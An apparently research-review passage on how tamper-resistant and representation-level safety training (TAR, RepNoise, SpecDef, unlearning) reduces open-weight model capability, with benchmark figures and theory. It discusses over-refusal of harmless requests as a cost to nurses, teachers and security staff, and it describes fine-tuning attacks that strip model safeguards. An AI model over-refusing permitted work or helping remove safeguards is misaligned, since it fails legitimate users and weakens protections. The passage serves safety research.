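# Costs of tamper-resistant and representation-level safety training to capability and usefulness

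## What deeper safety training is and which costs are measured

Tamper-resistant training and representation-level training are two families of methods that build safety into a language model more deeply than ordinary training does. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the model. Representation-level training acts on the model's internal computations, not only on its output. Either can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and most of the people who notice will be users with no harmful intent. The size of this loss matters most for models that anyone can download, because they have few other protections.

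### Open weights and the safeguards that survive release

A language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This term is more accurate than the common "open source" because most developers of these models withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

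Much of the attraction is that users can change the model. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, lets a hospital adapt a model to medical note-taking, or speakers of a minority language adapt one to their own use. Neither has to pay for the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. Users can also run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there.

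Developers also lose most of their control over a model when they publish its weights. A company that serves a closed model can filter requests and answers, monitor for patterns of abuse, and suspend accounts, all with tools that are separate from the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running an open model can trivially switch off a filter shipped with it. The developer also cannot take back a bad release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

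After a model is released, filters still prevent accidents and give honest developers a starting point for their own systems, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But they conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies against someone who wants to remove the filter.

Ordinary safety training is a weak safeguard. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns from a very large body of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good conduct, including refusals of harmful requests. This changes which answer the model tends to give, but much of what it could have answered stays in the weights. A later user's fine-tuning adjusts the same weights in the same way, and ordinary safety training does nothing to stop it from removing the refusals. Tamirisa,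 Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe such safeguards as trivial to remove with a little fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless training sets can also weaken the safeguards, even when the user doesn't intend it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

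Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations so that its safeguards stop working. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count both accidental damage and deliberate attacks as tampering in *TamperBench*, a suite of tests for such changes. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering within a stated budget. The budget is essential to the definition because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The practical aim is therefore to make tampering difficult. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since such attackers could train their own unprotected model.

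### Two aims and two kinds of method

Refusal training teaches a model to decline hazardous requests but leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that even a user who gets past the refusals obtains nothing useful. It needs two sets of training data, a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep. The retain loss is the part of the training objective that penalises damage to ordinary abilities.

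The methods differ in where they intervene. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. Representation-level methods work on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text, which change with each text while the weights stay fixed. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, pushes the activations behind harmful output away from their original direction. RepNoise (representation noising) trains these activations to resemble random noise. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to behave well while the trainer deliberately disturbs its activations.

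Aims and methods can be combined freely. Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR for both refusal and unlearning, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pursued unlearning by altering activations. The two kinds of method also overlap. RepNoise works on activations and is designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, while TAR includes a retain loss that keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

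A representation-level method need not be tamper-resistant, so its measured costs are not necessarily the costs of tamper resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues compared a model trained with representation rerouting, which was designed to resist hostile prompts rather than tampering, with the same model given ordinary refusal training. The rerouted model scored almost as well in conversation, at 8.0 out of 10 against 8.1. After tampering, however, harmful prompts succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time on the rerouted model and 72.5 per cent on the ordinary one.

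### Four costs and the people who bear them

Tamper resistance on its own is easy to achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting a model's weights with noise would do it, but the model would be useless. Anyone making a claim for a method therefore also has to report what the protected model (the model after safeguard training and before any tampering) can still do. In a review of the field, Casper and colleagues write that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to cause major losses of general knowledge and fluency.

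Capability cost is the protected model's score on a test minus the same model's score without the safeguard. It affects every user, including those who never ask about dangerous subjects, but it will affect some more than others. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning inherently reduces what a model can do. They also warn that in cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, it may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

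Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It probably affects nurses, chemistry teachers and security staff more than most people, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

Benign fine-tunability is how well a protected model learns a legitimate new task, compared with the unprotected model. Any loss affects downstream developers, often less wealthy ones who can afford a capable model only if its weights are open. The loss is a particular problem for open-weight release because letting others adapt the model is a large part of the reason for publishing its weights.

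Training compute is the extra processing that the safeguard requires. The developer uses it once, before release, whereas the other costs recur with every copy of the model. The following examples are invented.

| Cost | Model without the safeguard | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answers 70 of 100 pharmacology questions correctly | Answers 63 of the same 100 correctly |
| Over-refusal | Lists the household cleaners that nobody should mix | Declines to discuss the question |
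| Benign fine-tunability | After training on a clinic's records, codes 90 of 100 visits correctly | After the same training, codes 78 correctly |
| Training compute | Safety training occupies eight processors for one day | Safety training occupies the same eight for a week |

### How the capability tests are scored

Most capability figures in this field come from multiple-choice tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most common one, MMLU, which consists of four-option practice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In the original procedure, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, the most likely letter counts as its answer, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Guessing yields 25 per cent, so a model with that score has shown no knowledge.

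By 2024 the leading models all scored 86 to 87 per cent on MMLU, which made them hard to tell apart. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced 12,032 harder questions. Most have ten options but 17 per cent have fewer, so random guessing scores about 11 per cent. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program then searches the text for the chosen letter. If the program finds none, it picks an option at random, so even a model whose safeguard has left it writing nonsense will score near chance, not zero. Wang and colleagues also tried 24 prompt wordings. Scores moved by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 on MMLU-Pro, so a small difference between two MMLU results is unreliable if the teams worded their prompts differently.

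MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns. A second language model grades the answers, usually from 1 to 10, so there is no chance level to compare with. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. MT-Bench can detect clumsy or evasive writing that a multiple-choice test would miss. But differences in score are a poor measure of a safeguard's effect unless the underlying model is the same. Alongside the rerouted model, Tamirisa and colleagues list RepNoise at 6.2 and R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on adversarial input text, at 6.0. Those two safeguards were applied to older and different models, so subtracting their scores from 8.1 would attribute the underlying model's weakness to the safeguard.

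On WMDP, by contrast, the developer of a safeguard wants a low score. Its four-option questions cover knowledge that is closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but not directly dangerous. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Successful unlearning should lower the score towards the chance level of 25 per cent. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine the separate pieces of knowledge.

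The target of 25 per cent assumes that models learned the answers from the texts in the accompanying forget set, an assumption that has held up poorly. *SHRED* (2026), another unlearning paper, used a keyword comparison and found some trace of the correct answer in those texts for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. Many of the matches were coincidences of wording. A method that drives the cybersecurity score to chance has therefore probably erased more than its forget set contained, and the loss may include closely related knowledge of ordinary computing.

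Differences in score invite a further confusion. In the biosecurity experiment of Tamirisa and colleagues, accuracy on the retained MMLU subjects was 67.3 per cent without a safeguard and 54.7 per cent with TAR. One can express that loss in three ways:

- Capability cost: 54.7 − 67.3 = −12.6 percentage points.
- Relative loss: 12.6 ÷ 67.3 = 18.7 per cent of the original score.
- Loss of what the model knew beyond guessing: 12.6 ÷ (67.3 − 25) = 29.8 per cent.

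All three are correct, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. Papers do not always make clear which kind of figure they are reporting. Tamirisa and colleagues give TAR's average loss over three domains as "10.6%", which is a difference in percentage points. Hossain and colleagues use a relative loss when they limit the capability a model may lose in a tampering test to 10 per cent. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 41.0 on MMLU-Pro in tests by Wang and colleagues, that allows a drop of 4.1 points. The measured loss also depends on which subjects are included. Tamirisa and colleagues left the MMLU subjects related to each hazard out of their retain score, so the 12.6 points do not include any change in the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

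### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can show that some cost is unavoidable under stated assumptions, but it rarely gives the size of the cost in a real model. The main source for that is experiments by the people who invent the methods. They can compare one model before and after a single change, but they also choose the tests. Hossain and colleagues found that the inventors of TAR had reported MMLU scores while those of representation rerouting had used a different collection of tests, OpenLLM, so there is no common scale for ranking the two methods.

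Independent benchmarks provide that scale. Hossain and colleagues compared five protected models using the weights that the original teams had published, so a poor result cannot be due to a faulty reconstruction. However, they measured capability on only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores near 40 per cent, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about two percentage points, which can hide a small loss of capability.

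Tests of refusal and fine-tuning come closest to what users experience, but they cover only the requests and tasks their designers thought to include. Compute figures are exact for one model on one set of machines and should be applied to larger models with caution. Release decisions are the only evidence of how developers weigh the costs when their own products are at stake, and they are hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that a developer whose documents do not mention tamper-resistant training may not have used it, may have used it without saying so, or may have had no effective method to use.

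These findings are limited by the age of the evidence. Many of the founding experiments date from 2024 and used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-8B for TAR and Llama-2-7B for RepNoise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is about 15 times as large, and the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by less than a year. The 2024 experiments show how much capability and usefulness small models lost under the first versions of these methods, but not whether larger models would lose more or less.

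## Theoretical reasons to expect a cost

Overwriting a model with noise makes it perfectly tamper-resistant but useless. The theoretical question is whether a model can have perfect tamper resistance and still be as useful as an unprotected model, which has no resistance.

### Two losses in one objective

Most safeguard training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, a loss being a number that falls as the model does better:

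total loss = a × safety loss + b × retain loss

The safety loss is high when the model is dangerous or easy to make dangerous, and the retain loss is high when the model does ordinary work badly. The developer chooses the multipliers a and b. In TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues calculate the safety loss on a copy of the model that a simulated attacker has fine-tuned. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), who introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising*, explain that the retain loss is necessary because part of their safety loss trains the model to predict harmful text badly, which on its own can degrade the model's general command of language.

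Each ratio of a to b gives a different compromise between the two losses, as Tamirisa and colleagues found with TAR. The best compromises form a frontier, the set of models for which neither loss can be reduced without increasing the other. Any model that minimises the weighted sum is on this frontier, because reducing one loss without increasing the other would also reduce the sum.

To prove that safety training must reduce capability, one has to show that the two losses conflict, and the objective alone does not establish this. If one set of model weights minimised both losses, the frontier would be a single point and the ratio of a to b would not matter. Experiments alone cannot settle whether the losses conflict, because training may stop short of the frontier. The trade-off measured for one method may therefore be larger than the best possible method would require.

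A developer can also set a limit in advance on how much ordinary performance may fall. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a defence as successful only if the fall stays within a stated limit. They count an attack as successful only if the attacked model is still usable for ordinary work.

### The immunization conditions

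In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati and colleagues proposed four conditions for "immunizing" a model against harmful fine-tuning. They later designed RepNoise to meet those conditions.

| Condition | What the protected model must do | Cost that it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Stay below a set level of harmfulness, either however long an attacker trains it (strong) or for longer than the attacker can afford (weak) | None |
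| Stability | Do about as well as the original model on harmless reference tasks | Capability cost, and over-refusal if the tasks include harmless requests that look dangerous |
| Generalization | Resist harmful data that the developer did not have | None |
| Trainability | Learn a harmless new task about as well as the original model, in about as many steps | Loss of benign fine-tunability |

None of the four limits training compute. Resistance and generalization describe the benefit, but generalization probably also raises the costs. A safeguard that has to hold against unfamiliar kinds of harm must cover a wider range of subjects, including some that legitimate users work on.

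The original paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. The authors included it because commercial and scientific users gain so much from fine-tuning. They also expected that, without trainability, people with harmless aims would press for ways to undo the safeguard.

A later safeguard, SpecDef, meets some of these conditions but not others. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it rescales some of a model's weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The protected model gives practically the same answers as before, and its MMLU score did not fall at any of the three strengths tested. But further training fails on all data, including harmless data. SpecDef barely reduces capability because almost all of its burden falls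 on users who want to fine-tune the model. It may even hinder them more than a determined attacker, since, according to a proof in the same paper, someone with enough expertise can undo a broad class of such safeguards with limited resources.

### Entanglement

SpecDef can preserve capability because it does not try to remove anything. Methods that erase or scramble hazardous knowledge can also damage useful knowledge, because a language model relies on many of the same features, or internal patterns of activation, for both. This sharing is called entanglement. For example, a model explaining how a virus enters a cell uses many of the same features whether the person asking is designing a vaccine or a weapon.

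*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measures how entangled the forget set and the retain set are by comparing the spread of examples within each set with the distance between the two sets in the model's internal space. Every unlearning algorithm it tested did worse when the sets were more entangled.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, turned the idea into a theorem about image generators. They consider a model that must forget one concept, such as a horse, and keep others, such as a donkey. Their result is a lower bound on the damage:

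γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the share of the target's activation region that other concepts also occupy, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target. L measures how sharply the output can change as activations move. The damage, γ, is the average distance that erasure moves the other concepts' activations. With ε at 0.05, the damage is at least 0.76/L when κ is 0.8 and at least 0.19/L when κ is 0.2. With no overlap the bound is zero, so the theorem does not imply any damage.

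The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly with the activations and that any successful erasure moves the target's activations by some minimum distance. It also requires a regularity assumption to connect the overlap, which is a share of the target, to the damage, which is an average over everything else. This assumption is needed because a narrow target could lie entirely within the region that ordinary prompts occupy, yet erasing it could affect very few of those prompts.

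The experiments fit the theorem. On average across five target concepts, none of the 13 methods both suppressed the target more than 90 per cent of the time and scored above 80 out of 100 for preserving its neighbours. The most aggressive method scored 32 for the neighbours of "castle", which overlaps little with other concepts, and 2 for those of "dog", which overlaps a great deal. This is good evidence that overlap matters, but the experiments included no harmful concepts or language models. The formula also concerns shifts in activations rather than losses of accuracy, so it can't be used to calculate a capability cost in percentage points.

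### Conflicts during later fine-tuning

Overlap can also make a protected model harder to adapt. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, using linear models, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. They measured how hard a task is to learn by its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. The usual guarantee for gradient descent is that each step shrinks the squared distance to the best solution by at least a tenth when the condition number is 10, but only by at least a thousandth when it is 1,000.

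An immunized model should give the harmful task a high condition number and the harmless task a low one. If the two datasets vary along exactly the same directions, in the same order of importance, no linear feature extractor can maximise the harmful task's condition number while minimising the harmless task's. Performance on the original task can still remain unchanged, so the conflict affects only later training. The analysis assumes a squared-error loss and a user who trains only a final linear layer.

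The guarantee describes the slowest progress that gradient descent could make, and actual progress may be much faster. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number is not enough. In their analysis, which assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the gradients on harmful data must also be small. They report that a safeguard they built for language models on this basis largely preserves general usefulness and the ability to learn harmless tasks. Real harmful and harmless data are therefore probably less alike than in the worst case for linear models.

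A conflict could reach a legitimate user through the gradients used in fine-tuning. The gradient of a loss is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and each fine-tuning step moves the weights the opposite way. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) train a model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposing directions. Harmful fine-tuning therefore also severely degrades the model's general ability.

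Suppose that such a safeguard is in place, that the benign gradient has a squared length of 5, and that its dot product with the harmful gradient is −4.95. A user fine-tunes on data of which a share p resembles harmful data, perhaps because the user is a toxicologist. The combined gradient is (1 − p) times the benign gradient plus p times the harmful one. To first order, a step of size 0.1 changes the benign loss by

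−0.1 × [5(1 − p) − 4.95p]

A negative result is an improvement. The right-hand column of the table shows the same step when the two gradients are unrelated, so their dot product is zero.

| Share of harmful-like data (p) | Change in benign loss, opposed gradients | Change in benign loss, unrelated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.2 | −0.301 | −0.400 |
| 0.4 | −0.102 | −0.300 |
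| 0.6 | +0.097 | −0.200 |

If a fifth of the fine-tuning data is harmful-like, progress on the benign task falls by 40 per cent when the gradients are opposed and by 20 per cent when they are unrelated. With opposed gradients, fine-tuning makes the model worse at the benign task once the harmful-like share of the data exceeds about 0.50 (5 ÷ 9.95). A user with no harmful-like data loses no progress on the benign task.

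This is a toy model with invented numbers. It covers one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change direction as the weights change. It also treats all harmless data as having one gradient. The threshold of 0.50 depends on the gradient lengths chosen. Doubling the harmful gradient's length without changing its direction would make the dot product −9.9 and lower the threshold to about 0.34.

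### How large the cost has to be

The arguments so far show that a safeguard can reduce capability and that the loss grows with overlap, but other results suggest that the loss may be small. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed a user who trains a language model on a new task while penalising departures from safe answers. They proved that the loss of capability on the task is at most the strength of the penalty multiplied by the disagreement between the answers in the safety data and those in the task data, summed over the prompts that appear in both. The datasets disagree if, for example, the safety data contain a refusal to a question about mixing household cleaners and the task data contain an answer to it. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the bound is zero and the penalty does not reduce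 capability on the task.

That conclusion assumes the model can learn any desired answer to any prompt. This rules out entanglement, in which shared features can prevent a model from changing one answer without disturbing others. Still, the team's experiments with Llama-2-7B were consistent with the conclusion. The model's performance fell least on programming data, which had little in common with the general instructions used in place of safety data.

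A narrow target should also be cheaper than a broad one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) treats erasure as a transformation of a model's representations that leaves no information about a chosen concept. Producing random representations would achieve this and destroy everything else, just as overwriting the weights would. But the theoretical ceiling on what can survive is much higher:

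I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that the new representations Z keep about the originals X. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about X once the concept A is known. If X carries 10 bits and A accounts for 1 of them, Z can keep at most 9. The result assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that they outnumber the values of the concept, and that each belongs to only one value. For some data, Z cannot keep as much information as the right side allows. The measure also counts every bit equally, although many ordinary answers might depend on the lost bit.

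Mild interventions may also reduce capability only slightly. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. It finds that, for small vectors, good behaviour improves in proportion to the vector's length, while the chance of a correct answer to an unrelated question falls with the square of the length. Halving the length therefore halves the benefit but cuts the harm to a quarter. The theorems assume that the vector cleanly separates good answers from bad ones and acts as random noise on unrelated questions. The second assumption is doubtful for questions close to the hazard, where the vector's effect would be systematic. Users of an open-weight model could also leave steering out, since it is applied at run time, and the result may not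 carry over to training.

Retain data give the developer another way to reduce the damage. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that an algorithm with access only to the forget set cannot in general both forget thoroughly and keep the model useful. Two models can look almost identical but need very different corrections after the same material is removed, and the algorithm cannot tell which correction to make without the retain data. The exception is a model that has memorised its training data, because the algorithm could recover the information it needs from the model. The proof is a strong reason to use retain data, but it does not show that retain data can prevent the damage entirely.

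The main reason to expect tamper resistance to reduce capability substantially is that a safeguard has to withstand attacks its developer did not foresee, and engineers generally have to give up some performance for that kind of assurance. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a control system, which performs worse on average when it is designed to be robust to the worst disturbances. Hazardous learning may also be hard to confine. Li, Wang and colleagues blocked updates through the 10% of internal channels in each layer that they had identified as most sensitive to a forbidden topic, and the model still learned about three quarters as much as before.

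Capability loss could be small overall because dangerous knowledge is a tiny part of what a model knows, and better methods and retain data can protect much of the rest. In theory, damage is most likely in subjects close to the target, such as virology and computer security, and much less likely in law or history. The loss could therefore be large for some users and small for others, which an average score can hide. For example, if a safeguard lowered scores by 20 points in two of the 57 MMLU subjects and didn't affect the others, the average across subjects would fall by only 0.7 points.

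## Experiments on capability loss from tamper-resistance training

There are theoretical reasons to expect a loss of capability, but they don't establish its size. Tamirisa and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained with TAR. These models lost between 7.5 and 12.6 percentage points on MMLU, depending on which hazard they were protected against. Later teams report much smaller losses, but mostly for other kinds of safeguard or on other measures of capability.

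### How TAR trains a model

TAR first installs a safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then trains the model so that the safeguard survives fine-tuning.

When the aim is to restrict hazardous knowledge, the first stage is random mapping. The trainer assigns a fixed random direction to each token (a word or part of a word) in the forget set. Training then turns the model's activations at every layer towards those directions on hazardous text. A second term in the loss, ordinary next-token prediction on the retain set, limits the damage to the model's other capabilities. When the aim is refusal, the initial safeguard is the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had.

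The second stage repeats a cycle, 750 times for knowledge restriction and 100 times for refusal:

1. Copy the current model and briefly fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points during that fine-tuning, compute a tamper-resistance loss on the copy. The loss is high when the attack is working.
3. Compute the retain loss on the current model itself, without any attack.
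4. Adjust the current model's weights to reduce both losses, and discard the copy. This is the outer update.

In symbols, the outer update is

new weights = old weights − η × (λ_TR × g_TR + λ_retain × g_retain)

where g_TR and g_retain are the gradients of the two losses and η is the step size. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain correspond to a and b in the general objective. An exact g_TR would have to account for how a small change in the starting weights alters every later step of the attack, which is too expensive with billions of parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. They compute the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

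The tamper-resistance loss depends on the aim. For knowledge restriction, it rewards high entropy, which means spreading the attacked copy's predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. An earlier approach maximised the attacker's prediction loss instead. When the team tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back. With the entropy loss, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the attack.

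For refusal, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO) as the loss. Each harmful request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the loss is high if the attacked copy of the model no longer favours the refusal.

The retain loss also has two parts: next-token prediction on ordinary text, and the squared distance between the current model's activations on that text and those of a reference model. The choice of reference model could affect how much capability is lost, but the paper is inconsistent about it. The equation uses the model after random mapping, while the pseudocode uses the original model. If the equation is right, this term keeps the activations close to those of a model that has already lost some capability.

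### Losses on MMLU

The table compares TAR with RMU, the unlearning method that alters activations and was introduced with the WMDP test. All values are percentages of questions answered correctly. The WMDP rows are averages over 24 to 26 tampering attacks.

| Measure and safeguard | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained MMLU, no safeguard | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
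| Retained MMLU, RMU | 65.8 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Retained MMLU, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| WMDP after tampering, no safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| WMDP after tampering, RMU | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| WMDP after tampering, TAR | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

TAR reduced capability by 12.6 points for biosecurity, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. RMU reduced it by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and three other unlearning methods by 0.7 to 2.3. But the unlearning from those methods did not last under tampering, which restored 86 per cent of the biosecurity accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 17 per cent for TAR.

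The average loss of 10.6 points comes from three separate models, each protected against one hazard. A developer would presumably want all three protections in one model, and the average can't be used to predict the loss in that case. The losses might add up, or they might overlap, since much of the damage could be to the same general abilities.

The capability loss also did not track the amount of hazardous knowledge removed. Before any tampering, TAR had lowered WMDP accuracy by 42.4 points in biosecurity but only 19.4 in chemical security, with nearly the same loss on MMLU. In cybersecurity, it lowered WMDP accuracy by 22.8 points, with a smaller MMLU loss than in either of the other domains.

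The forget sets may explain part of this. For cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues used about 18,000 write-ups of hacking contests, which have little in common with most MMLU subjects. For biosecurity, they used text that a language model had labelled as cellular biology, together with a general biology dataset. Much of that text is ordinary science, so forgetting it is likely to do more harm to the model's other abilities, as the theory of entanglement predicts. The loss for biologists is therefore probably larger than 12.6 points, a figure that excludes the subjects closest to the hazard.

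The loss depends partly on the method. The team adapted two older techniques that also train against simulated fine-tuning, and both reduced capability more than TAR did, although neither was built for large language models. MLAC, originally for small text classifiers, left retained MMLU at 49.1, 47.8 and 36.0 in the three domains. SOPHON, originally for image models, left it near the chance level of 25 in all three, despite heavy tuning.

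These are corrected results. After releasing the paper, the team discovered that one of its retain datasets, a collection of instructions and answers, contained a significant amount of forget-set material. The retain loss therefore rewarded the model for keeping some of the knowledge that the other loss was removing, which left a weakness that prompts could exploit. When the team cleaned the data and retrained the models with the same settings, the weakness no longer appeared. The team also fixed an error in how the data were shuffled, after which the safeguard's resistance to the longest attacks varied from run to run.

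### Losses in conversation

The refusal version of TAR lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. The loss from TAR itself was probably larger than 1.8 points, because the team measured the lower score after giving the protected model 100 further steps of ordinary instruction training to improve its benign performance.

After tampering, the TAR model was only modestly safer than the ordinary refusal-trained model, with harmful prompts succeeding 63.9 per cent of the time against 72.5 per cent. Before tampering, it was worse at conversation and also less safe, with harmful prompts succeeding 31.4 per cent of the time against 14.7 per cent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritise safety before tampering, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard such as representation rerouting.

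They nevertheless conclude that benign capabilities are "largely preserved", because TAR's MT-Bench score of 6.3 is higher than those of some fairly capable open-weight models. They leave the full effect on capability to later work. They also describe the score as comparable to those of other safeguards, but the nearby scores belong to RepNoise and R2D2, which started from older models. Representation rerouting, the only other safeguard that started from the same model as TAR, scored 8.0. A user deciding whether to accept the safeguard would compare Llama-3 with and without it, and that difference is large.

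The MMLU results also fit poorly with the claim. In their work on gradient sealing, Li, Wang and colleagues required a protected model to keep at least 95 per cent of the original's usefulness. TAR lowered the three models' MMLU scores by 18.7, 17.2 and 11.0 per cent of their original values, so all three would have missed that standard if MMLU were the measure. Most of the model's ability survived, and further training on economics still improved it. But a loss of this size could cancel much of a newer model's advantage over an older one.

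### Which parts of TAR cause the loss

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained partial versions of the biosecurity model, which show what each stage contributes. The version labeled "simulated attacks only" was trained with the second stage but without random mapping.

| Version | Retained MMLU | WMDP before tampering | WMDP after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
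| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both stages, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random mapping alone lowered MMLU by 7.6 points, and simulated attacks alone lowered it by 4.8. The sum, 12.4 points, is almost the same as the full method's loss of 12.6. This is consistent with each stage causing a fixed share of the loss, but does not establish it.

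The fourth row rules this out. With λ_TR at 1, the model that went through both stages scored 62.5, 2.8 points higher than the model trained with random mapping alone. The second stage repaired part of the first stage's damage, presumably because its retain loss is in effect further training on ordinary text. With λ_TR at 4, the second stage lowered the score by 5.0 points. The second stage both causes and repairs damage, and its net effect depends on λ_TR, so the near-perfect sum at λ_TR = 4 is probably a coincidence.

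The stages also protect against different things, so a developer can't simply drop the one that reduces capability more. Adding random mapping to the simulated attacks lowered the MMLU score by 7.8 points and improved resistance to tampering by only 0.3 points. Without random mapping, however, the released model still answered 47.3 per cent of the biosecurity questions before tampering, more than it answered on average afterwards.

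The multiplier is where the developer has the most control over the cost. Compared with no safeguard, the λ_TR = 1 model gave up 4.8 points of MMLU and lowered the hazardous accuracy that tampering could recover by 30.6 points. Raising λ_TR to 4 cost another 7.8 points of MMLU and lowered recovered accuracy by another 4.7. (The paper's caption describes this last improvement as nearly 10 per cent, but its own figures give 4.7 points.) The price of each point of resistance was:

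- From no safeguard to λ_TR = 1: 4.8 ÷ 30.6 = 0.16 points of MMLU.
- From λ_TR = 1 to λ_TR = 4: 7.8 ÷ 4.7 = 1.66 points of MMLU.

The milder setting provided 87 per cent of the strongest setting's resistance with 38 per cent of its capability loss. Per unit of resistance, the remaining gain reduced capability about ten times as much. On these figures, much of TAR's reported loss comes from aiming for the strongest resistance, and a developer could reasonably have chosen the milder setting.

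The comparison warrants caution because it covers one hazard and two settings, and because the WMDP figures are averages over many attacks. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so if the higher multiplier mainly helped against the strongest attacks, it was more useful than the average indicates.

Adding one more kind of simulated attack to the training strengthened protection, lowering average accuracy after tampering from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent. The addition may also have reduced capability, but the published results don't show whether it did, because the comparison gives no MMLU score for the narrower version.

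### Later methods

In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025) report the smallest loss of any of the later teams. They tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, the largest more than three times the size of the one used for TAR. They report a loss of less than 0.5 per cent on MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For a model that scores 70, this is at most half a point. They repeated the claim in the March 2026 version.

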